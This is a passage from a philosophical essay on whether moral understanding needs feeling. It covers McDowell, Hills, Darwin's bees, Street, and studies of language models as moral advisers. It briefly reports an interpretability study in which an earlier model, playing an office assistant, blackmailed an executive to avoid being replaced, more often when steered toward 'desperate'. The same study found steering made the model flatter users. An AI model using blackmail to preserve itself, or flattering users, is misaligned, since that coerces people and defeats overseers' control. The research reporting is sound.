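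1. To apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, a person must see what the earlier cases have in common.
2. Cruel acts have nothing in common, described neutrally, that sets them apart from other acts.
3. What they do have in common is visible only to someone who tries to make sense of the concern behind the word.
4. So an outsider who makes no such attempt cannot apply the word correctly to new cases.

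McDowell was arguing against the theory that a word like "cruel" combines a neutral description with an attitude of disapproval. If so, an outsider could learn the description and ignore the attitude. R. M. Hare, who held such a theory, replied that a hard-bitten person who did not value kindness could still predict what others would call kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare simply assumes there is a neutral pattern for the hard-bitten person to follow. Hare also seems to have thought that McDowell required the outsider to share the community's values, when McDowell required only that he try to make sense of them. Bernard Williams similarly held that an observer can learn to anticipate how people use such a word without sharing their values, provided he grasps its point in imagination.

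The second step is the most doubtful. According to Blomberg, Simon Blackburn thinks "funny" has no neutral pattern behind it but "cruel" does, and the outsider's last definition did come close to one. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that even if the step is true, it may show nothing special about moral words. Perhaps no one could describe what all beliefs have in common without using psychological terms, but it wouldn't follow that learning the word "belief" takes a special feeling. Väyrynen also notes that McDowell doesn't claim to have proved that there is no neutral pattern, only to have removed a prejudice against the idea. Jonathan Dancy has argued that a learner might pick up a word with no such pattern from enough examples, as a neural network could, and language models may now make it possible to test this.

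McDowell's argument does not fit Ingrid very well. She would get the teacher's case right, so if the argument applied to her, it would show that nobody like her could exist, rather than that she lacks understanding. It probably doesn't apply to her, because she has spent years studying why people mind cruelty. To rule her out, McDowell would have to add, and separately defend, the claim that nobody can make sense of a concern without having felt something like it. Hume would have agreed with that claim, since he thought people form their idea of a passion from having felt one. Blomberg also complains that neither McDowell nor Williams makes clear how grasping a concern in imagination differs from sharing it.

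### The case that she understands and doesn't care

The story gives Ingrid all the abilities Hills requires, so on Hills's account she understands why Tom's act was wrong, and if she doesn't care, that is a fault in her character. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, supports the same verdict by arguing that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong, and that there is no separate mental state of "grasping" that someone with this knowledge might lack. Others accept that grasp is a kind of knowledge but would probably deny that Ingrid understands. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, grounds this knowledge in a person's moral appreciation, which is connected to the virtues.

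Paulina Sliwa's account also seems to favour Ingrid, who has the ability to know right from wrong, even though *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives weight to first-personal experience. An experience can be important for acquiring an ability without being part of it. People need water to learn to swim, for example, but they still have that ability when they are standing on the beach. On this reading, Ingrid understands morality if she really has the ability, but we may doubt that anyone could acquire it as she did.

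*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* objects to defining understanding by abilities at all. Someone who is asleep still has all six abilities, so having them can't be the same as having understanding present in mind. Using them can't be the same thing either, because a person may reflect on why eating meat is wrong without explaining it or drawing any conclusion. The paper concludes that the abilities are signs of understanding and not what it consists of. Hills could reply that she is describing a standing skill, which people can have without using it. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that her account leaves out some conscious state, which need not be an emotion.

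### The hedge fund manager

*The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) describes a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. He agrees that this would be wrong, and can explain that people who could no longer afford the medicine could reasonably reject any principle that let him profit at the expense of their health. He also judges similar cases correctly, so he has the abilities on Hills's list. But he sees no reason to justify himself to these people. He believes that he should do whatever makes the most money, so he buys the rights and raises the price.

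Dishaw thinks the ruthless manager lacks moral understanding as well as concern, and compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but can't resist the profit. The weak-willed manager lacks only the right motivation, whereas the ruthless one never reaches the conclusion, because he doesn't see that the wrongness of an act bears on what he should do. In Dishaw's view, no skill in explaining why acts are wrong could make up for this.

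Someone might defend Hills by saying that the ruthless manager doesn't know what wrongness is, and so can't understand why raising the price is wrong. Dishaw replies with the example of a woman who believes that "bachelor" also covers husbands who haven't spoken to their wives for over a month. She can still understand why her unmarried brother is a bachelor, because the explanation doesn't depend on her mistake. Likewise, raising the price is wrong because of what it does to patients. This explanation doesn't include the fact that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it, so the manager can miss that fact and still understand why raising the price is wrong.

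Howard used a similar case to argue that moral understanding involves motivation. Dishaw rejects this because the weak-willed manager sees how the wrongness bears on what he should do and still isn't motivated. So we can't tell from Ingrid's lack of feeling whether she understands in Dishaw's sense. If she concludes that she shouldn't betray Clara because it would be wrong, she sees what the ruthless manager misses, even if she feels nothing about it.

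Dishaw adds that a person who understands how something bears on what to do must think of it as important. A sentimentalist will ask how anything could be important to Ingrid. She might answer that she treats Clara's trust as settling what to do and doesn't keep looking for something to gain by betraying it. Whether she could do that depends on whether a being without feeling can have goals, which Hume largely denied.

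Alternatively, the ruthless manager may have made no mistake. Dishaw thinks that giving everyone reasons to act is part of what morality is. Some philosophers think instead that people's reasons depend on what they want. On that view the manager, who wants only money, may be right that the wrongness of raising the price gives *him* no reason to stop. He would still be a bad man, but not because he had failed to understand something.

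### What depends on the word

We can see how much of the dispute is verbal by describing Ingrid without the word "understanding". She gives correct verdicts, explains them and extends them to new cases, but she has never felt guilt or concern. Hills and Kauppinen could both accept this description and still disagree about whether she fully understands. Ordinary speech supports both answers. People say a death "hasn't sunk in" for someone who knows about it, but they also say a heartless swindler understands perfectly well what he is doing.

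Howard allows that "moral understanding" may be a bad name for a state that is partly non-cognitive. Kauppinen takes a similar approach to the dispute about whether moral judgments must motivate. In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, he argues that moral intuitions motivate by their nature and moral beliefs do not, so each side is right about one kind of moral thought. We could likewise say that Ingrid has explanatory understanding but lacks the grasp that comes with feeling.

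Even if everyone accepted those labels, they would still disagree about whether wrongness gives the ruthless manager a reason, and no definition of "understand" will settle that. They would also disagree about how feeling affects conduct. Kauppinen thinks that people find it harder to explain away a wrong that they feel. In his example, someone knows it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians, but may still persuade himself to do it for a military advantage. Feeling might well restrain him. But Kauppinen also mentions that the man is angry with the enemy, and Ingrid would have no such anger to overcome.

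Whether anyone could acquire Ingrid's abilities without feeling is also a factual question. Kauppinen predicts that people who can't feel guilt will struggle with new situations, and psychopaths' poor judgments about causing fear are some evidence that feeling helps. We can't answer the question from Ingrid's story, because a philosopher can give an imaginary person abilities that no real one could acquire. We would need to test a real learner that had picked up moral words and explanations without feeling anything.

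## Language models as moral advisers

Like Ingrid, the chatbots that people now ask for moral advice in a sense learned about morality largely by reading. A chatbot runs on a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing, including fiction, news and conversations, and then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. Nobody knows whether such a model feels anything. It has no heartbeat or hormones, and it has never had a secret betrayed. If it feels nothing but understands why what Tom did to Clara was wrong, then moral understanding does not require feeling.

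### How people rate the advice

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a computer's answers from a person's, and the computer passes if they can't. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues adapted the idea to morality in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They described ten misdeeds, half of them moral, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half merely conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each was or wasn't wrong, then paired the best answer to each with the first answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. They compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written half of them.

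Participants modestly preferred GPT-4's answers overall. Across the ten pairs, the average participant judged GPT-4's answer more intelligent about three more times than the student's. The margin was about one pair for virtue, and there was none for compassion. When the researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, between 58 and 82 per cent of participants identified it, depending on the pair. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants recognise them. But 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice, and as many mentioned length, since GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer.

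A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that people were rating the style. In the robbery case, for example, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 called the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's sentence sounds more expert, but the student's reason is arguably just as good.

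*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Scientific American reports, warned that such findings should be treated with caution because the columnist's questions are so difficult. That seems right. The paper's title claims only *perceived* expertise, and someone who can't tell which answer to a hard question is correct can still recognize the better-written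 one.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these results are out of date. Several recent publications also tested old models. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* appeared in March 2026 but used GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's advice about 54 per cent of the time when they didn't know its source. *A moral Turing test*, from August 2026, used two versions of the still older GPT-3.5.

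### Wording that should not matter

A good explanation of a verdict is less impressive if rewording the question would have changed the verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for such faults in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more strongly than people.

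A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when the researchers reversed the question. Such a model may answer no when asked whether to report a colleague, then contradict itself by answering no when asked whether to keep quiet. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more realistic situations, where people showed neither.

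The bias towards inaction is the less damaging of the two. Some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that favours inaction may have a defensible view. But no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question calls for a yes or a no.

Other researchers found similar faults. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, could change models' answers by relabelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be relied on. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that in 2023 ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice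 on the two best-known dilemmas also became more utilitarian from one version to the next. One possible reason the paper suggests is that calculating totals is easier to build into a model than respect for rights, whereas a person who changed their mind like this might have met a new argument.

The faults extend beyond wording. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested nine popular models in 50,400 trials and found that protected attributes, such as race and sex, biased every model's choices in ethical dilemmas. The direction of the bias varied with the model and the dilemma.

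### Good answers and good reasons

Martin showed that someone can reach the right verdict without grasping the reason for it. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities raised the same problem about language models in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. One of the researchers is Joshua May, who doubts that stray emotions have much effect on moral judgments. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where May works, the paper argues that current tests can't establish competence and sets out how to design tests that could. The researchers think people need evidence of competence before they rely on a model for decisions such as allocating organs for transplant.

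Such a test could use Tom's case. A competent judge should change the verdict if Clara had told him something she was happy for everyone to know, but not if her name were Claire or the possible answers carried different labels. Cheung's and Oh's experiments tested models with changes that should not affect the verdict, and the models often failed.

Competence in this sense is close to what Hills means by understanding, and it doesn't require feeling either. The evidence for her six abilities is uneven:

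1. **Following someone else's explanation.** The advice studies don't test this, because the models in them gave explanations and received none. Chatbots restate and criticise their users' arguments every day, so they can probably do it in ordinary cases.
2. **Explaining a verdict in one's own words.** This ability has the best support, from the ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even if style accounts for part of the models' advantage.
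3. **Concluding from the reason that an act was wrong.** GPT-4 managed this with plain wrongs such as the robbery. In dilemmas, the habit of answering "no" suggests that the conclusion did not always come from the reason.
4. **Drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.** This has the weakest support. Two descriptions of the same case are as similar as cases can be, and models sometimes judged them differently.
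5. **Supplying the reason for a given verdict.** Models do this fluently. But ChatGPT could argue for either side of the same dilemma, so its fluency doesn't show that it could tell the right reason from a plausible one.
6. **Supplying the right reason for a verdict on a similar case.** GPT-4 found suitable reasons for several quite different wrongs. They were familiar wrongs, however, and the reason was usually obvious from the description.

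The last point applies to much of the research. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that existing tests give models the morally relevant features and score their verdicts instead of their reasoning. Anyone who reads that Clara told Tom something in confidence already knows what to look for, but in a year of office emails the confidence might take up one line. A model that reasons well about betrayal might still fail to notice one, as Clara's autistic colleague failed to notice that she was upset.

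There is also evidence that a model's explanation does not always describe how it reached its answer. Models tend to appeal to duties when they reason step by step before answering, but appeal more to consequences when they justify an answer afterwards. People's explanations may be unreliable in the same way, if Haidt is right that people find their reasons after they have judged.

By Hills's standard, the models in these experiments had a patchy understanding of morality. But their lack of feeling, if they do lack it, does not explain the gaps well. Sentimentalists would expect a being without feeling to go wrong where psychopaths do, for example by failing to see what is bad about frightening someone. The models had different faults, such as preferring the word "no" or being swayed by the label "(A)", which sympathy would not prevent. A better-built model could lose these faults without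 acquiring any feelings.

### Extending the word "cruel"

McDowell's argument leads to a more specific prediction, that a learner who doesn't try to make sense of why people mind cruelty will be unable to apply the word "cruel" to new cases. Anyone can test this by telling a current chatbot about the teacher who read a pupil's love poem to the class. It will almost certainly call her cruel and mention the pupil's humiliation. This test is much weaker than an experiment, because the model's training data may include many novels in which teachers humiliate pupils. Still, models plainly extend the word beyond a memorised list of examples.

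If language models can use a word like "cruel" correctly without any concern about cruelty, McDowell seems to be wrong, and Dancy seems right that a network could learn such a word from enough examples. But McDowell's outsider had only neutral descriptions to work with, whereas language models learned from writing that calls people heartless and describes their victims' tears. To predict what a humiliated pupil will say next, a model may need some representation of why people mind humiliation. It would then resemble Bernard Williams's observer, who grasps the point of a word without sharing the values behind it. A fairer test of McDowell would require a model trained on text without any words of praise, blame or emotion, but removing them would leave little text to train on.

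Sentimentalists can also reply that people sorted acts into cruel and kind by feeling pity and anger, and wrote down the results. A model that finds the pattern in their writing relies on a distinction that feeling produced, much as Mary learned in her black-and-white room which things people call red.

In some of the evidence, language models do seem to borrow their moral judgments from people. In *A moral Turing test*, the GPT-3.5 models answered dilemmas from Joshua Greene's research and, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily if it was impersonal. Greene explains the human pattern by a feeling of alarm. GPT-3.5 probably felt no such alarm, and more likely learned the pattern from the writing of people who had. Models don't copy people exactly, though, since they have a habit of answering "no" that people don't share.

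Language models could understand morality even though they borrowed their moral ideas from people. A historian born in 1990 knows the First World War only from other people's reports, and may understand it better than many who fought in it. But the borrowing limits what we can conclude from the models' success, because they resemble one unfeeling man among people who feel, not a species without moral sentiments. Their success suggests that a learner can understand morality without feeling if others have felt, but it gives no reason to think that beings who had never felt anything could have arrived at the idea of cruelty.

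### Emotion concepts inside a model

It is uncertain whether language models are unfeeling learners. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, when given dilemmas, occasionally refused to choose, on the grounds that an AI has no personal feelings or moral preferences. They chose when the researchers insisted. Training shapes a model's statements about itself, so neither a denial of feeling nor a claim to have it is good evidence.

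Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate", the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. After some cleaning, the result was a "vector", a pattern in the numbers that stands for that emotion.

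To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words, the researchers used a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, most clearly just before the model's reply, even though nothing in the message expressed fear.

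The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers offered it pairs of activities and scored each activity from its choices, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector on an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive about his affair to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer.

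Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they don't imply any subjective experience. There is good reason for this caution, because the same vectors respond to the user's emotions, a fictional character's and the assistant's own. They also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. (The researchers allow that the model might keep track of a lasting state in a way their method missed.) A novelist needs the concept of terror to write about a frightened man, but doesn't need to be afraid. Unlike the novelist, though, the model also acts as one of its characters, and its concept of desperation then influences what it does.

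For Hume, the thought of grief becomes grief if something makes it lively enough. By liveliness he meant a quality of experience, so when the researchers strengthened a vector in the model, they could have made a thought livelier in his sense only if the model has experiences.

The findings make language models a less clear-cut test of rationalism. Even if a model has no feelings, representations of emotion affect its choices, so it isn't guided only by principles free of emotion. In one conversation, a user wanted to make a game more engaging for young, low-income players who were already spending heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms to those players, and the model then refused. The researchers didn't suppress the vector in this case, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the refusal. A useful experiment would be to weaken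 the emotion vectors and check whether the model could still recognise new kinds of cruelty. If it couldn't, the concept of emotion would play part of the role that sentimentalists assign to emotion itself.

### Whether a moral machine would need feelings

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", which behave like moral agents but have no inner experience. In her view, nobody who hasn't felt pain can understand what it is to inflict it, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything or act for moral reasons. This condition is more basic than sympathy, since a psychopath meets it by having felt pain. A language model doesn't meet it if it feels nothing. Her claim about pain is probably too strong, because a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we assume they can understand why it is wrong to burn someone. But these people have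 been frightened and unhappy, so Véliz could instead argue that a being needs to have suffered in some way.

Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even to a machine with feelings. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam is shallow in a way that someone using an app to calculate mortgage payments is not. Anybody could do the mortgage calculation for the borrower, but the decision about his father is Adam's, and so will be any remorse. Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A machine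 has no such life, so at best it could offer "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

This argument is persuasive about Adam, but it mainly concerns who can make a decision or speak with authority. It doesn't show that the app fails to understand why the decision is hard. People often judge actions that pose no dilemma for them, as Clara's colleagues judge Tom's. Sparrow allows that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is worth the same whoever gives it, but he thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. If moral understanding includes that kind of wisdom, a machine lacks it, as does a thoughtful twenty-year-old who has never faced such a choice.

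Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, take the opposite view of emotion. They argued in 2007 that a machine could take people's suffering into account without having emotions, and that people who get carried away by emotion can stop following their principles. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas that they built with colleagues. A medical ethicist considered each response to a case, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, and scored how strongly it involved four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The ethicist also said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all these verdicts and could predict the ethicist's verdict on new cases.

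MedEthEx can hardly have felt anything, but a human being had to do the most demanding part, which was to see that a refusal raised a question of autonomy and judge how serious it was. The Andersons don't claim that such machines are full moral agents. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they say that ethical machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They count this as an advantage because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically and think the designers should take the blame.

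The experiments on emotion vectors partly support the Andersons' distrust of emotion, at least for emotion concepts. Pushing a model towards desperation made it resort to blackmail more often. Pushing it towards calm, happy or loving patterns made it flatter users more, but pushing it away from them made it harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model with all its negative emotion patterns suppressed might not recognise a situation that calls for concern.

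## Darwin's bees: creatures with other basic values

Language models learned their moral ideas from human writing, so they can't show what a morality with a different origin would be like. Charles Darwin imagined one in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience, though not necessarily a human one, if it became about as intelligent as a human being. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

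Darwin expected such creatures to feel guilt because of how he thought conscience arises. A social animal enjoys the company of its fellows and has some sympathy for them. These social instincts are always present, whereas an urge such as hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall afterwards. An animal intelligent enough to remember its actions will feel dissatisfied, or even miserable, when it sees that it has satisfied a passing urge at the expense of these instincts. Language then lets the community tell its members how to behave, and habit strengthens their obedience. So an intelligent worker bee who spared her brother in a moment of pity might be ashamed of it the next day. This bee has moral feelings about different acts than we do, whereas Ingrid could explain betrayal but had never felt guilt.

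### Sisters, brothers and the good of the hive

Real worker bees drive out or kill the males, called drones, usually at the end of summer. Drones gather no food, and after the mating season they only eat the colony's stores. Darwin thought the bees' hatred of their close relations had been "of service to the community".

Genetics suggests a further reason. A female bee develops from a fertilised egg and has two sets of genes, one from each parent. A male develops from an unfertilised egg and has a single set, all from his mother. Biologists measure relatedness by the chance that one animal shares a given gene with another by descent:

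- **Worker to full sister.** Half of a worker's genes come from her father. Her full sister has all of these, because he has only one set to pass on. The other half come from her mother, and her sister has each of them with a chance of one half. The total is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.
- **Worker to brother.** Her brother has none of her father's genes, and has each of those from her mother with a chance of one half. The total is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼.

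Human brothers and sisters are related by one half. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton argued that natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the relatedness, is greater than what the helper loses. Honey that could keep either a brother or a full sister alive does three times as much to spread a worker's genes if the sister eats it.

But most workers in a honeybee hive are only half-sisters, because the queen mates with a dozen or more drones. If twelve drones father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between workers is ¼ + ½ × 1⁄12, or about 0.29, which is barely more than their relatedness to their brothers. The drones' idleness therefore probably explains the killing better. Relatedness also doesn't explain why a queen would kill her daughters, who carry half her genes.

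We also can't infer what an intelligent bee would care about from how its instinct arose. Suppose the drones learned to gather their own food. If the workers then spared them, the bees would care about the good of the community, as people do, and would have reached a different verdict from ours only because their circumstances were different. If the workers still thought killing the drones was a sacred duty, their basic values would be alien.

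Darwin's theory shocked many readers, and *The Times* condemned it for undermining the foundations of social order, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that the bees reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin replied in his second edition that Cobbe had overlooked how the bees' instincts served the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a superior bee would look for a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls. Those societies show that intelligent creatures can still choose harsh methods, but they don't show what a bee would conclude if she thought hard about her duty.

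### Street's dilemma

Human values have an evolutionary history too, which Sharon Street uses to argue against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Most people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Natural selection would explain this, because creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. On Street's account, people inherited inclinations rather than opinions. These inclinations were rougher, like a chimpanzee's apparent sense that help calls for help in return, and they shaped the opinions people later formed.

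Humans would have had different moral opinions if they had evolved differently. If they had evolved like lions, men might feel a duty to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not blame them. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might value their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community.

A realist has to explain how this history is related to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street's argument is that no explanation will work:

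1. Natural selection has strongly influenced human values.
2. If realism is true, natural selection either had no relation to the moral truth or led people towards it.
3. If it had no relation to the truth, human values are probably mostly false, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they were not.
4. The claim that it led people towards the truth is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one that doesn't mention moral truth.
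5. So a realist must accept a far-fetched scepticism, a coincidence or a poor scientific explanation.

Street compares the first possibility, in which evolution had no relation to the truth, to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. The boat could arrive only by luck. One objection is that people can steer, by thinking about their inclinations and rejecting some of them. Street agrees, but argues that they can test a value only against their other values. If all the values they started with came from a process unrelated to the truth, comparing them will make them more consistent but not more accurate. Street's argument answers Sidgwick better than Darwin's reply does. A thoughtful bee would test her duty to kill her brothers against her other values, and if she cared most about the hive, she might well find the duty consistent with them.

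The other possibility is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Derek Parfit, a leading realist, suggested to Street that natural selection gave humans the ability to respond to reasons, as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. Someone who thinks a favour calls for a favour in return will tend to return favours, which can be an advantage whether or not the thought is true. The thought links a situation to a useful response, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling one's hand away.

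Street gives three reasons for preferring this account. It is simpler, because it doesn't require moral truths. It is clearer, because a moral truth, unlike a predator, can't physically harm those who fail to notice it. It also explains more. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now think is wrong. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency by the help that group members gave each other. A realist who agrees that the tendency is mistaken can't say it arose because people recognised a truth.

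If realism is true, a human and a bee who disagree about killing brothers can't both be right. But each inherited the inclinations that suited her ancestors, so the human needs some reason to believe that hers, and not the bee's, led towards the truth. Street avoids this problem by making value depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. On this view, the bee and the human can each be right about what she has reason to do.

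### What realists say in reply

William FitzPatrick disputes how much evolution explains about our moral beliefs. Natural selection may have given people a general ability to reason, which they have since used to discover things that were no use to their ancestors, such as theorems about prime numbers. He thinks they could have discovered moral truths in a similar way, through long traditions of argument, and that science hasn't shown otherwise. Street admits that the evolutionary part of her argument is speculative. FitzPatrick's reply is most convincing for beliefs that go against evolved inclinations, such as the belief that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own. It is less convincing for the belief that parents have special duties to their children, which natural selection would lead us to expect.

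Russ Shafer-Landau compares moral beliefs with beliefs based on the senses. Nobody can check that the senses are reliable without using them, but it is still reasonable to trust them. So the lack of an independent check shouldn't by itself make moral beliefs unreasonable. Corin Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* describes Katia Vavova's related argument that Street's reasoning works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a discussion on a philosophy blog, suggests that people can legitimately assess a few of their beliefs using the rest, but that the whole system is never really in dispute at once.

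Street answers that the senses are different, because the best explanation of why people believe in predators is that there were predators. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that a belief is reasonable only if the facts help to explain it. The more serious problem for these replies is that an intelligent bee could use them too. She could assess her values a few at a time and find them satisfactory, so the replies may show that people are entitled to keep their moral beliefs without showing that the bee should give up hers.

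David Enoch tries to explain how evolved values could be roughly true without anyone having perceived a moral truth. He assumes that survival is usually good. Natural selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so their values will tend to be correct. This explains why the match between evolved values and moral truth is no coincidence, but only to someone who already accepts that survival is good, a judgment that natural selection would have produced whether or not it was true. A bee could assume that the survival of the hive is good and conclude by the same reasoning that bees are usually right about killing their brothers. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Marc Artiga (2015) defends the tracking hypothesis itself, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

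In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) compares moral truths to those of logic and mathematics, which are not discoveries about the natural world. Numbers aren't physical objects, but this doesn't make arithmetic doubtful. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* gives Parfit's best-known example: anyone can see that they have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not they care about it now, just as they can see that 1 + 1 = 2. Parfit also expected people to agree about such matters if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He could say that the bees' history had distorted their judgment, but he would then have to explain why human history hadn't distorted ours.

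Even if he could, it is unclear how much the discovery would change. Justin Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that if what we ought to do is simply a matter of fact, knowing it still doesn't settle what to do. A bee might accept as a fact that killing her brothers was wrong and still wonder whether to stop.

### Consistent agents with monstrous values

Bees at least care about the hive, but in a 2009 paper Street went further and defended "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values seem bizarre or horrifying but who have made no mistake about the facts or in their reasoning. One is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. His other values all fit with this one, so thinking more carefully would not change his mind.

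Constructivists can still say that such an agent is sometimes wrong. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street says that Ann does have a reason, because it follows from what she values. But if nothing else in her outlook conflicts with counting grass, she has made no mistake in valuing it. By the same reasoning, Caligula has a reason to torture people, and many philosophers think this refutes the theory.

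Street accepts the conclusion. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that strictly moral reasons may differ from the reasons a person has overall. She can then say that torture is morally wrong but deny that this gives Caligula a reason to stop. He would be like the hedge fund manager who agreed that raising the price of a medicine was wrong but saw no reason to care. Other people would still have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up.

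Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, and Parfit thought him plainly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes how Street makes such a man seem more reasonable. In her version, a man called Indy undergoes a psychological change every Tuesday that leaves him calmly detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the pain of hot coals. He expects this, so he doesn't mind scheduling an operation for a Tuesday.

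The post objects that Indy may care about suffering in the usual way, since on Tuesdays he doesn't suffer. We could test this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and telling him that on Tuesday a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment never begins. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

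This is a good objection to using Indy as the example. But Street could still defend a man who chose Tuesday, because the man has contradicted neither himself nor the facts. Parfit would say he has failed to respond to a reason, and Street would say there is no such reason unless it comes from his own outlook. The example makes Parfit's view attractive but does not prove it. It also differs from Darwin's example because nobody knows how such a man could come about, while we know how natural selection could produce a creature that kills its brothers.

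### Creatures that will meet again

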